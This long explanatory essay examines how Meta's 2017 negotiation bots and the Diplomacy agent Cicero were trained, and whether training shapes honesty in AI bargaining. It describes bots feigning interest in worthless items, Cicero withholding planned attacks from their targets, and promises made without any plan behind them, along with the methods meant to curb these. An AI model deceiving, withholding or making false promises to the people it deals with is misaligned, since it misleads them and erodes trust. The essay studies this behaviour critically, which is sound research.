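# Meta's 2017 negotiation bots and Cicero: can training shape how an AI agent bargains?

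## What were Meta's two negotiating agents, and what can a developer shape?

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has twice published an AI agent that negotiates with people in written English. The first, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), was a nameless chatbot that bargained over small piles of books, hats and balls. The second, Cicero, played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where the other players weren't told that one of them was a machine. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Both agents came from the company's research laboratory, FAIR, and Mike Lewis was the lead author of the 2017 paper and a corresponding author of the Cicero paper.

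The 2017 bots learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them, though nobody had programmed them to mislead. Cicero's developers tried to make it "largely honest", but critics later found false promises in its game records. Both cases are evidence of how much control training gives a developer over how an agent bargains.

Meta's purpose hardly changed in the five years between the two agents. The first bots reached the press in June 2017 with AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), and Facebook presented them as a step towards a personalised digital assistant. Meta wrote on Cicero's project website that it hoped similar technology would one day negotiate on people's behalf. So each game stood in for a situation in which an agent bargains for its user against somebody else, and in that situation a feint that helps the user harms the other party.

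*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) described this problem before Cicero existed. It argued that agents with partly conflicting interests have an incentive to deceive, that cooperation can also fail because neither side can make a credible promise, and that society will have to work out which communication norms machines should follow. Bakhtin and colleagues quote a later article led by Dafoe, which proposed Diplomacy as a place to study these issues. The question has since become practical. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models trained for their own gain bargain harder and less honestly, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists deceptive bargaining among the ways agents can fail when they do business between organisations.

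### The two games

In the 2017 game, two players see the same pool of five to seven objects. Each also sees a private list of what the objects are worth to them, and the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Every object has value for at least one player and some have value for both, so they cannot both score 10. The players take turns writing messages until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

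Lewis and colleagues print a conversation that shows why the players have reason to talk. The human and the bot had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. For the human, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2; for the bot, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. They agreed that the bot would get the book and hat (10 points) and the human would get the balls (6 points), for a total of 16. Had the human taken the book as well, the human would have scored 9 and the bot 4, for a total of 13. The players share an interest in finding out who values what, but they have opposed interests in how the gains are divided. Honest talk helps with the first but can hurt with the second, because a player who reveals that the balls are worthless to them will find it harder to demand something in return for giving them up.

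Diplomacy has the same mixture on a larger scale. Seven players, each running a European power of the years before the First World War, compete for a map of 75 regions. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 regions that are supply centres. There are no dice. On a normal turn, a player orders each army or fleet to hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually prevails, and equal support usually produces a standoff. Units can support those of another power, and a player without allies makes little progress, so most of the talk concerns who will support whom.

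Trust matters because of the order of events. Before the spring and autumn moves, players talk privately in pairs and may promise anything. All seven then submit their orders simultaneously. No agreement is binding, so a player who leaves a border open because of a neighbour's promise only finds out whether the neighbour meant it when it is too late to respond.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's league, play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If three survivors held 16, 10 and 8 centres, they would receive about 61%, 24% and 15%. Squaring favours the leader, so a player who cannot reach 18 centres is still tempted to take a few from a trusting ally.

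### How the agents learned

Both agents use neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that are adjusted during training. In imitation learning, developers give the network recorded examples of what people said or did, and adjust the numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to what the person in the record said or did next. Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the object game with each other, and collected 5,808 conversations. For Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 human games of Diplomacy, which included nearly 13 million messages.

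Training a model to imitate people does not reward it for getting a good deal. If the people in the recordings mostly tell the truth, the model will mostly produce similar true-sounding sentences, and if they bluff, it will reproduce their bluffs about as often as they occur. It may also negotiate poorly. After this stage of training, the 2017 bots wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a numerical reward instead of human examples. Choices that lead to high rewards become more likely. For the 2017 bots, the reward was the agent's own points in the final deal. Each conversation received one score, which the training procedure used to adjust the probability of every word the agent had written. This method doesn't distinguish a persuasive true sentence from a persuasive misleading one, so if both bring in 8 points, both become more likely.

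A learner needs thousands of practice partners, and people are slow and expensive, so developers often use self-play, in which the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. This works extremely well in games where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, such as chess, and for some algorithms there is a proof that it leads to a strategy nobody can beat on average. The proof does not extend to games that involve cooperation, where two copies can settle on conventions that suit each other but that no human shares. When Lewis and colleagues let both bots learn, the conversation drifted away from human language, so they froze one bot as a plain imitator, let only the other learn, and mixed in further rounds of imitation.

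The Cicero team had met a similar problem in Diplomacy without dialogue, where an agent trained through self-play did badly among several humans. They addressed it by penalizing the agent for straying too far from human play. Cicero's planning component learned from self-play, but the team didn't use reinforcement learning on the conversation itself because simulating all the dialogue would have taken too much computation. The language model learned by imitation instead, so no reward acted directly on how it worded a promise.

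### Lies, feints, silences and broken promises

The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) brought the charge of dishonesty against Cicero to a wide audience. It defines deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition is deliberately neutral on whether an AI system has beliefs or goals of its own. It also covers several kinds of conduct that training may affect quite differently.

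In another conversation from the 2017 paper, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. The bot first offered the human the ball in return for everything else, and the human refused. It then asked for just the hats, the human accepted, and the bot got 10 points. The bot had feigned interest in the books and then conceded them as if that were a compromise, but it made no false statement about them because it only proposed ways to divide the items.

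If the bot had written that each book was worth 2 points to it, that would have been a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the usual condition for lying, that the speaker believes the statement is false. Belief is an awkward notion to apply to software, but Cicero computes its moves before it writes, so a workable substitute is to call a message a lie if it contradicts the action Cicero plans when it writes the message.

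The difference between a feint and a lie can be small. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language models in realistic negotiations, uses an automated judge that counts a false claim about one's own budget or limits as a lie only if the speaker presents it as concrete fact. Saying "I'd like the books" would not count as a lie, but saying "I can't accept a deal without two books" would if the player could accept one.

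Suppose instead that the bot had asked for the hats at once and never mentioned that the books were worthless to it. It would have been withholding, which means leaving out something that would help the other side, without saying anything false. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, nobody can lie by omission, but some AI researchers treat silence as deceptive in certain settings. One experiment in *The Point of No Return* (2026) labels it "deceptive" when a seller conceals a known fault after the buyer asks a question aimed at it. That seems right when the question is direct, but it would be a strange standard for the object game, where keeping one's values private is part of the set-up.

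A broken commitment means saying that one will do something and then not doing it, whether or not one meant it at the time. In Diplomacy, for example, France might tell England that its fleet will leave the English Channel and then keep it there. Players have many chances to do this in Diplomacy but almost none in the object game, where a player who agrees to one division and enters another wipes out both scores. Because the rules already made betrayal pointless, the 2017 bots' clean record on promises is weak evidence about their training.

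For Park and colleagues, an honest commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it, and the speaker must then uphold it. If France never intended to move the fleet, its promise was dishonest from the start. If France did intend to, but changed its plan after a better offer from Germany, the promise was honest when made and later broken. England sees the fleet in the same place either way, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what France planned when it wrote the message. A developer who gets an agent to make only honest promises has not ensured that it will keep them.

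### Where a developer can act

*CICERO*, Meta's 2022 announcement of the agent, lists two problems as still open: making a language model reliably follow a chosen intention, and deciding what that intention should be. Even after choosing the intention, a developer can work on making the model follow it in several quite different places.

| Point of action | 2017 negotiators | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
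| Training data | Conversations between paid players | Messages and moves from human Diplomacy games |
| Reward | The agent's own points in the deal | Expected game score, with a penalty for departing from human play |
| Link from plans to words | No separate plan; one network learns both the talk and the final division | A planner chooses moves, and the language model writes messages to match |
| Filters on output | None for honesty; one version simulates how the talk might continue and picks the message with the best expected score | Checks that reject nonsense, messages at odds with the plan, and messages likely to cost it points |
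| Rules of the setting | Conflicting entries score zero for both | Promises bind nobody |

Only the data and the reward are training in the strict sense, because they determine how the numbers inside the network change. The link from plans to words is partly design and partly training, since engineers decide that a planner will steer the language model and then train the model to follow it. A filter changes nothing inside the network, so the messages it used to reject come back if it is switched off. If Cicero's messages match its plans because of how its parts fit together, we can conclude little from its apparent honesty about whether reward alone could have produced the same conduct.

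The rules of the setting are the influence furthest from training and possibly the strongest, as the object game's treatment of conflicting entries suggests. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that sanctions against agents that broke promises helped keep the laboratory's own Diplomacy agents honest. But a developer can count on such rules only in its own game or laboratory. A company that sells a bargaining agent chooses the agent's data, reward and filters, but usually can't set the rules of the market where the agent is used.

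## How did the 2017 negotiators come to feint?

Lewis and colleagues first trained their negotiators to imitate people, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and finally had them simulate conversations to choose each message. Imitation should have kept feints rare, because the people in the data seldom misled each other, but the reward and the simulations could both make feints common.

### Imitation, then points

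The workers who supplied the 5,808 conversations earned 15 cents for each one, plus 5 cents if they scored the full 10 points. The conversations were short, with about seven messages of seven or eight words each. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. Lewis and colleagues describe them as generally honest. The pay may partly explain this, since a worker who pushed a deal from 6 points to 8 earned nothing extra.

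The bot that learned from them was a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It first receives six numbers, which give the quantity of each of the three types of object and what one of each is worth to the bot. It then learns to predict each word of the conversation, whichever player wrote it, and finally the division that the players entered. Because it learns both players' words, the same network can play the partner, which the later stages depend on.

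The imitation bot gave in too easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides about the project, Lewis shows it answering a demand for everything with "Sounds good to me!" This happens partly because there are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counter-offer, so any particular counter-offer has a low probability. The bot therefore tends to accept even when refusing would have earned it more.

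Reinforcement learning changed which messages the training favoured. The learning bot went through 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation bot. After each one, every word it had written received credit for the outcome:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's own points in the final deal, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation in words, and t is the position of the word xₜ. The discount γ was 0.95, which gives words near the end more credit than words near the beginning. The procedure adds up these terms over all the words the bot wrote. A word with positive credit becomes more likely in that context, and a word with negative credit becomes less likely.

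Suppose the average so far is 6 and the bot gets a 10-point deal. The last word of the conversation gets a credit of 4, and a word 45 words earlier, in the opening message, gets 4 × 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.4. If the talks collapse, r is 0 and the last word gets −6. The formula doesn't include the partner's score.

An opening feint that led to a good deal would therefore get only about a tenth of the credit that the closing words get. Any other opening that preceded a good deal would get as much credit as the feint. With a few thousand conversations to learn from, this is a weak signal for learning a two-step manoeuvre, though a much better one for learning to hold out at the end.

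### Simulated endings

The last stage does not change the network. Before sending a message, the bot samples 10 candidates from the trained network. For each candidate, it runs 5 simulations, called rollouts, of how the rest of the conversation might go, writing both players' lines itself. It calculates how many points it would get at the end of each rollout, and lowers that figure if it is uncertain whether the two players would enter the same division. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

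Lewis and colleagues give deception as an example of the more complex strategies that rollouts allow. They write that because people in the data were generally honest, a model trained to imitate them would probably give a deceptive message a low likelihood, but the message may earn a high reward. Nobody designed the feint, but the designers understood that their method could produce such messages and counted this as a strength.

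An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the imitation bot would open with a certain feint 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten drafts contains it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Suppose also that the feint's five simulated endings are worth 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 points, an average of 8, and that the best honest draft averages 7. The bot will then send the feint whenever it is among the drafts, so the feint will open about 18% of conversations instead of 2%, even though the network is the same. If reinforcement learning had also raised the feint's underlying chance from 2% to 4%, it would appear about a third of the time.

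However, five endings are a small sample. If one of the 10s in the example had been a 5, the feint would only have tied with the honest draft. The bot picks the message with the highest of ten noisy averages, so it chooses some messages only because of luck, and a pointless request for a worthless object could easily be one of them.

One measurement suggests that the simulations (rollouts) mattered more than the reward training. Lewis and colleagues checked how highly each bot ranked the message a person had actually sent at a given point, out of 2,083 messages written by people. The average rank was 522nd for the imitation bot and 518th for the bot with reinforcement learning, but 844th for the imitation bot with rollouts and 860th for the bot with both. These ranks don't measure feinting, but they show where the bots' choices moved away from people's. A developer who wanted this bot to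 feint less might have achieved more by changing how it selected its messages than by retraining it.

### What did asking for the books gain?

Lewis and colleagues illustrated deception with a conversation from the bot that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. In it, the bot asked for four books that were worthless to it along with the two hats, then gave the books up. For the human, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

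| Division | Bot's points | Human's points |
|---|---|---|
| Bot takes the hats and books (its opening offer) | 10 | 2 |
| Bot takes the hats (the final deal) | 10 | 6 |
| Each takes one hat, and the human takes the rest | 5 | 8 |

The opening offer would have given the bot the same 10 points as the final deal, because the books were worth nothing to it. The human would have got 4 points fewer by accepting. So if the feint helped the bot, it did so by changing how the human responded to the next offer. Someone who has just turned down 2 points may be glad to take 6. If the bot had begun by asking for only the two hats, the same person might have pushed for one of them, and giving it up would have lowered the bot's score by 5 points.

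This is plausible, partly because players in this game have to guess each other's values from what they ask for. In Facebook's blog post about the project, Lewis and colleagues write that a player who asks for the ball presumably values it highly. The human probably did conclude that the books mattered to the bot. But we can't tell from one conversation whether that conclusion changed the outcome, because we don't know how the same person would have answered an honest opening. The low first offer also carried a risk, since people sometimes walk away from a partner who seems greedy.

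The only false statement in the exchange came from the human, who turned down the ball, saying it was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points. The human may have meant only that 2 points were too few.

Lewis's slides contain another example, under a heading describing the models as "apparently deliberately deceptive". The bot seems to have asked for the ball and two hats, though the hats were worth nothing to it, and then settled for the ball and one hat. This is consistent with a feint, but equally consistent with a bot that simply asks for more than it needs.

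### Bargaining with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the bot on Mechanical Turk. They told workers that their partners were human, and few appeared to realise otherwise, so people were mostly reacting to how the bots bargained and not to the idea of dealing with a machine. The averages for all conversations count failed negotiations as zero.

| Version | Bot's average | Human's average | Conversations ending in a deal | Bot's average when there was a deal |
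|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The bot with both methods outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the imitation bot lost by 4.7 to 5.8. But the bot with both methods was trained to maximize its own score, and its hard bargaining earned it no more than the imitation bot got, because over 40% of its conversations with people ended without a deal. The version with rollouts alone earned the most.

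Its partners fared worse. Together, the two players averaged 8.8 points per conversation, compared with 10.5 when the bot only imitated and about 12 when two people played each other. The points were lost in conversations that ended without a deal. When the hard bargainer did reach a deal, 82.4% of the time neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 66.2% for the imitation bot.

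In the blog post, Lewis and colleagues say their best bot matched human negotiators, since it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That fairly describes how the bot did against its human partner, but it leaves out that both ended up with fewer points than two people negotiating with each other usually got.

Against the frozen imitation bot it practised with, the same agent had won by 8.3 to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. It had learned to beat a partner that tended to give way when the agent kept insisting, whereas people often preferred no points to giving in. In one conversation in Lewis's slides, the agent writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while its partner asks whether it is reading the messages.

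He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found the same stubbornness in a cruder form. They trained a bot with Facebook's published code and a frozen partner, but left out the rollouts and the further rounds of imitation. The bot typically settled on an offer and kept repeating the same sentence. Only 33% of its conversations with people ended in a deal, compared with 70% for a bot that only imitated. They too explain that the simulated partner agrees after a few rounds of insistence, whereas real people get annoyed. Training on this reward most readily produces stubbornness when little else restrains the bot.

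The bots picked up another habit that looks more misleading than the feint. They would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from the human data, where a message that begins with agreement usually comes at the end of a conversation and the other player rarely reopens the bargaining. The network would reproduce this pattern when simulating its partner's replies, so a counter-offer would look more likely to succeed if it began with "Deal".

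Something similar happened in the conversation about one book, one hat and three balls. The bot asked for the book and the hat, and the human refused. The bot then answered, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat." There was only one hat, so the bot was repeating its original demand. The human asked whether they would get all the balls, which the bot had offered in its first message, and then accepted.

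### How good is the evidence of deception?

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their models feigned interest in a worthless object and later conceded it. They give no rate, and they don't say how often the imitation bot or the human players did the same. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether the models were feinting or just habitually asking for a lot.

There are good reasons to suspect that the bot habitually asked for nearly everything and then backed down. Large demands earn more points when a partner is willing to give up everything, and including worthless objects in them doesn't lower the score. In a conversation that Lewis and colleagues present as a real compromise, the bot began by asking for all the books and hats, worth 9 points to it, and settled for the hats and a ball, worth 7. It bargained in much the same way in the conversation where the books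 were worthless to it. A bot that always did this would appear to feint whenever the objects it gave up happened to be worth nothing to it.

The feints could also have come from people. The blog post calls feigned interest an effective tactic that people use regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the workers as generally honest. If some workers did feint, the network could have learned the tactic by imitating them, and the bots could then have chosen it more often because it scored well in rollouts. Nobody would have programmed the bots to feint, but they wouldn't have discovered the tactic themselves.

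An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could take negotiations in which some object is worthless to the bot and compare how often the trained bot and the imitation bot ask for it. They could then make the trained bot open honestly in half of its conversations and check whether it scored fewer points in those. If the trained bot asked for worthless objects no more often than the imitation bot did, or if honest openings did not lower its score, there would be little reason to think that it had learned to feint. Lewis and colleagues report no such test.

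"Deal or No Deal?" says that deceit requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, and that children learn it relatively late. But the paper's method has no separate model of the partner's beliefs. It predicts the partner's next words, and a bot can learn that certain words tend to come before a good deal without representing why. The bots could still have deceived people in the sense used by Park and colleagues, but only if they regularly caused false beliefs. A count of how often they did so would have helped to determine this.

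Later accounts make the finding sound firmer than it is. Park and colleagues describe the AI's "deceptive plan" to feign interest and then pretend to compromise. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites the 2017 paper as finding that self-play increased the rate of lying. The 2017 paper reports no such rate, and asking for a worthless book isn't a lie. Later experiments, including those in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), do measure deception in this game.

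The 2017 results show that the bots sometimes made requests that would mislead a person about what the bots valued. The method could clearly favour such requests, but it remains unproven that the bots made them because they worked.

### Drift from English and the "shut down" story

The public heard less about the feints than about a side effect of some early training runs. In those runs, both bots learned from the reward, and after thousands of conversations they produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". The reward required only matching divisions and a good score, not English, and because both bots were changing, each could adapt to the other's odd wording. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave an example reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes, in which one bot says "the" five times and the other might take it to mean five copies of an object.

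It is hard to say how much of a language this was. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the bots had, in some sense, a simple language they could use with each other. He and his colleagues describe the same kind of output as degenerate and ungrammatical. The 2017 paper mentions the drift only in passing and includes no test of whether the repeated words carried information, so some of them may have carried none.

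Freezing one of the bots took away most of this freedom. The frozen partner had learned only from human conversations and could not pick up a new code, so inventing one would do little for the bot that was still learning. Lewis and colleagues also made one imitation update on the human data after every four updates from the reward. A bot that He and colleagues trained without these imitation updates was repetitive, which suggests that freezing the partner is not enough on its own.

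Even with both precautions, some drift remained. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts what a person will write next. On test conversations, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitation bot to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues point out that this need not mean worse English, because a bot with a different strategy will say different things.

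Updates on human data pull a bot back towards what people write. This works well against gibberish, which people don't write, but much less well against feints, because feints consist of ordinary requests. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) dealt with drift in this game by using the reward to train only the part of the network that picks a general course of action, not the part that puts it into words. Cicero's developers also separated the choice of action from the wording, by other means.

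The press story began with a phrase in Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017, where Lewis and colleagues explained that they had kept one bot fixed because the agents had otherwise "developed their own language for negotiating". A month later, a Fast Company site ran an article asking whether we should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. Around the end of July, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut its bots down. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traced the version that spread in India to a news agency, which had relied on a Tech Times report that linked to a story on the website Inquisitr.

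Facebook had not shut the project down. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped the runs in which the English had broken down and changed the training. They had already done this by the June blog post, which describes the fix, but newspapers reported a "shutdown" in July. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and objected that it confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told Sneha that he too understood Facebook to have reprogrammed the bots.

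There was also no evidence that the bots were trying to hide something. Their odd phrases arose because their reward didn't depend on using English, and other researchers were already deliberately getting agents to invent simple languages. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, caused similar alarm in early 2026 when some bots appeared to ask for private channels. Kahn (2026) argues in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that the cause this time was probably different. The Moltbook agents were no longer learning, and were most likely imitating text from their training data, which Batra believes included coverage of his own experiment.

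Drift caused by reinforcement learning is still a problem, and it now affects much more capable systems. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reasoning models trained with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. Its results suggest that the models began to depart from ordinary language during that training, as they learned unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

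## How was Cicero made to say what it planned to do?

Unlike the 2017 bots, Cicero's language model learned to write only by imitating people, so it could not learn to mislead from a reward. But Diplomacy players lie, and the model could learn to lie by imitating them. Cicero's developers therefore gave it a plan and trained it to write messages that matched the plan.

### From plan to message

According to Meta, Cicero first predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far. A planning algorithm improves that prediction and picks moves for Cicero and for the player it is about to message. The language model then drafts several messages that fit those moves, and filters reject the bad ones. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays the last moves it chose.

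The planner passes the language model a set of moves called the intent. It lists orders for Cicero and the message's recipient, covering the current turn and up to the next turn on which units can move. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the actions the two players would most likely take if neither wrote anything more. If Cicero is playing France and the intent has England supporting a French army into Burgundy, the language model might generate a message requesting that support from England.

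The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It first learned to fill in missing pieces of internet text, and then learned from human messages on the website webDiplomacy. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the model's input for each message includes the sender's conversations with all six other players, the recent moves, the current position, and a rating from 1 to 5 of the sender's skill. During games, Cicero always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate strong players.

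A model that simply imitates human messages learns P(y | x), the probability of a message y given everything the sender could see, x. Cicero's model learned P(y | x, z), where z is the intent. In training, z is a label attached to a human message, and in a game, the planner supplies it. If the model has learned to rely on z, the planner can steer what it writes by choosing z.

This only works if the intent labels fit the messages. The webDiplomacy records contained what people wrote and how they moved, but not what they intended, so the team had to infer an intent for every message.

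### Taking liars at their word

Bakhtin and colleagues decided against labeling each message with the moves the two players later made, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message.

Suppose France writes to Germany, "I'll stay out of Burgundy," and then moves an army from Paris to Burgundy. If the training data labels that message with the move France actually made, it pairs a promise to stay out of Burgundy with a move into it. After enough examples like this, the model learns that players who are about to enter Burgundy often promise not to. When Cicero's planner chooses the same move, the model may well write the same lie.

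Now suppose the label says that the army stays in Paris. The model then learns from the same sentence how a player who is staying in Paris talks about Burgundy. When the planner chooses the attack, the model is no longer likely to make the promise, and is more likely to announce the move, ask for help with it or write about something else.

The team therefore wanted labels that matched what each message said, even when it was a lie. They trained a second network, the intent model, to predict players' moves from the position and the conversation. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. They also added two invented messages in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." This made the model predict moves as if both sides had agreed to any proposals. For example, the label for "Can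 you move Munich to Burgundy?" would include that move, even if the army's owner had refused in the real game.

But if the intent model had been trained on every game, it might have learned that players with a weakly defended neighbour tend to attack, regardless of what they have promised. It would then have labelled France's promise with the attack. To avoid this, the team trained the model on what they called a "truthful" subset of the data, which left out the turns that seemed most likely to contain lies.

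### The lie score

Nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy games, so the team looked for them indirectly. A player who has just been betrayed may well begin the next turn by complaining. The team collected a set M of messages such as "you lied to me last turn" and used a dialogue model, trained without intents, to estimate how likely each was:

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(i writes m to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over the messages m in M

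Here sₜ is the current turn, Dₜ is its conversation, and sₜ₊₁ is the start of the next turn, when everyone has seen the moves. The sum is the total probability that player i sends player j one of the complaints. The lie score L is the highest total for any pair of players. It measures how natural a complaint would be, so a turn can score highly even if the real victim said nothing.

Suppose France has broken its promise about Burgundy, and the model gives a 0.4% chance that Germany will open with "you lied to me last turn" and a 0.2% chance that it will send another complaint in the set. If no other pair has a higher total, the lie score is 0.006. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

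The score does not distinguish a lie from a broken commitment, since the victim may complain about either. This hardly matters for labelling, because in both cases the player's words don't reliably predict their moves. The number of lies the score missed matters more. The team chose 5% as a cut-off, not as an estimate of how often people lied, and Brown and colleagues report no test of the score against known lies.

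A related experiment suggests how accurate such a method can be. In *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) tried to detect nonsensical Diplomacy messages from the probability of replies such as "I don't understand". Six of the paper's seven authors also worked on Cicero. With 14 handwritten replies, the method caught 37% of the nonsensical messages in the test set, but only about 20% of the messages it flagged were nonsense, compared with 12% of all messages. With better replies found by an automatic search, it caught 51%, and 29% of the messages it flagged were nonsense.

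Scoring lies was easier in one respect, because each turn was scored after the moves were known. Filtering by the score probably still removed many honest turns and left many lies in. That may have been good enough, since the intent model only needed data in which messages predicted moves better than before.

Meta's researchers used the truthful subset to train only the intent model, which played no part in Cicero's games. Brown and colleagues used the intent model to label every message in the training data, and the dialogue model learned from all of them except about 20,000 that the team held back for validation. The dialogue model therefore learned from liars' messages too, but with labels assigned as if the lies were true. The phrase "truthful subset" has led to a misunderstanding on this point, and Park and colleagues write that Meta's researchers trained Cicero itself on the subset.

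To check the labels, the researchers wrote down the orders that each of 194 messages referred to, then counted how often the intent model's prediction contained those orders. Each row below adds one change to the version above it.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% |
| Starts from a network already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
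| Adds the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Learns only from the truthful subset | 97% |

The truthful subset contributed 4 of the 20 points, or about eight messages. That is the smallest of the three gains, although it cut the remaining errors by more than half. The subset should matter most for messages that were lies, but Brown and colleagues don't report how many of the 194 messages were lies.

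### Supplying the true plan

Good labels teach the language model to write messages that follow the intent it is given, but they don't ensure that the intent matches what Cicero plans to do. Cicero's planner could have chosen to attack Burgundy while giving the language model an intent in which the army stayed in Paris. The model would then have written a convincing promise to stay.

The team instead had the planner choose a single action for Cicero and used it in the intent for every message, whoever the recipient was. Bakhtin and colleagues say this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Honesty helps coordination because an ally can't support an attack without knowing where it will go.

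They also name two drawbacks. Cicero might leak its plans, for example by telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. And when the plan was hostile, the language model sometimes received an input unlike those it had trained on, because people in conflict rarely state their intentions honestly. The labelling method probably made this second problem worse, because it gave peaceful labels to the false promises of players who were about to attack, so even fewer messages to a victim carried a hostile label. We therefore expect the model to follow its intent least reliably when Cicero wrote to a player it was about to attack, which is also when a false promise does the most damage.

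The team relied on filters to limit both problems, including one that rejected messages likely to lose Cicero points. But the language model had also learned from people to leave some plans out of its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues show messages it wrote for England in the same position under three different intents. In one, England sends an army to Norway and moves aggressively into the Barents Sea, against Russia. The model's message to Germany mentions both moves, but its message to Russia mentions only the first: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" It wrote the same message to Russia under another intent, in which England supported France into Belgium and did not threaten Russia.

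The message contradicts neither plan, but in the first case it leaves out the move that Russia would most want to know about. The model had learned from people who seldom warn their victims, so it could omit the attack without any rule to do so. The labels were based on reading messages at face value, so they couldn't supply what the messages left out. Another network, also trained on human games, helped determine whether Cicero should write to a player at all.

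The Cicero team answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, said there that Cicero always gave its dialogue model the action it intended to take, but he acknowledged that Cicero might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it was going to attack.

The intent included moves for the recipient as well as Cicero's own plan. The planner considered moves for the recipient that were reasonably likely under both a prediction of what the recipient would do and a prediction of what people in that situation would talk about. It then picked the one with the highest expected score for Cicero. Cicero's suggestions to an ally were therefore moves that the ally might plausibly make and that would benefit Cicero.

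To save time, Cicero filled in the moves for future turns with a model that imitated the intents behind human messages, not with its planner. If Cicero wrote "I'll support you into Munich next turn," it might have had no plan to do so, only a prediction of what a person would say. Such a promise would not be a lie in the sense of contradicting Cicero's planned action, because there was none. But the recipient might still rely on it.

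Intents also left out much of what players talk about, including their reasons, past events and the plans of third parties. So when Cicero explained an old move or reported what Russia had told it, basing what it wrote on its true plan did little to keep the message accurate. The team considered intents that covered third parties' actions or set the tone of a message, but decided these would be harder to label and plan, and more likely to give the language model unfamiliar inputs.

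The league's five-minute turns could also keep Cicero's messages from matching its latest plan. So that Cicero could reply fast enough, the team used a separate machine for its conversation with each player, and only messages from that player interrupted the machine's work. A message to England could therefore be slightly out of date if Cicero had just agreed on something with Germany.

### How closely did the messages follow the plan?

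Two expert Diplomacy players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations from human games.

| What the model could see | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the position | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.2% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and position | 83.3% | 84.1% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, position and intent (Cicero) | 92.9% | 87.3% | 37.3% |

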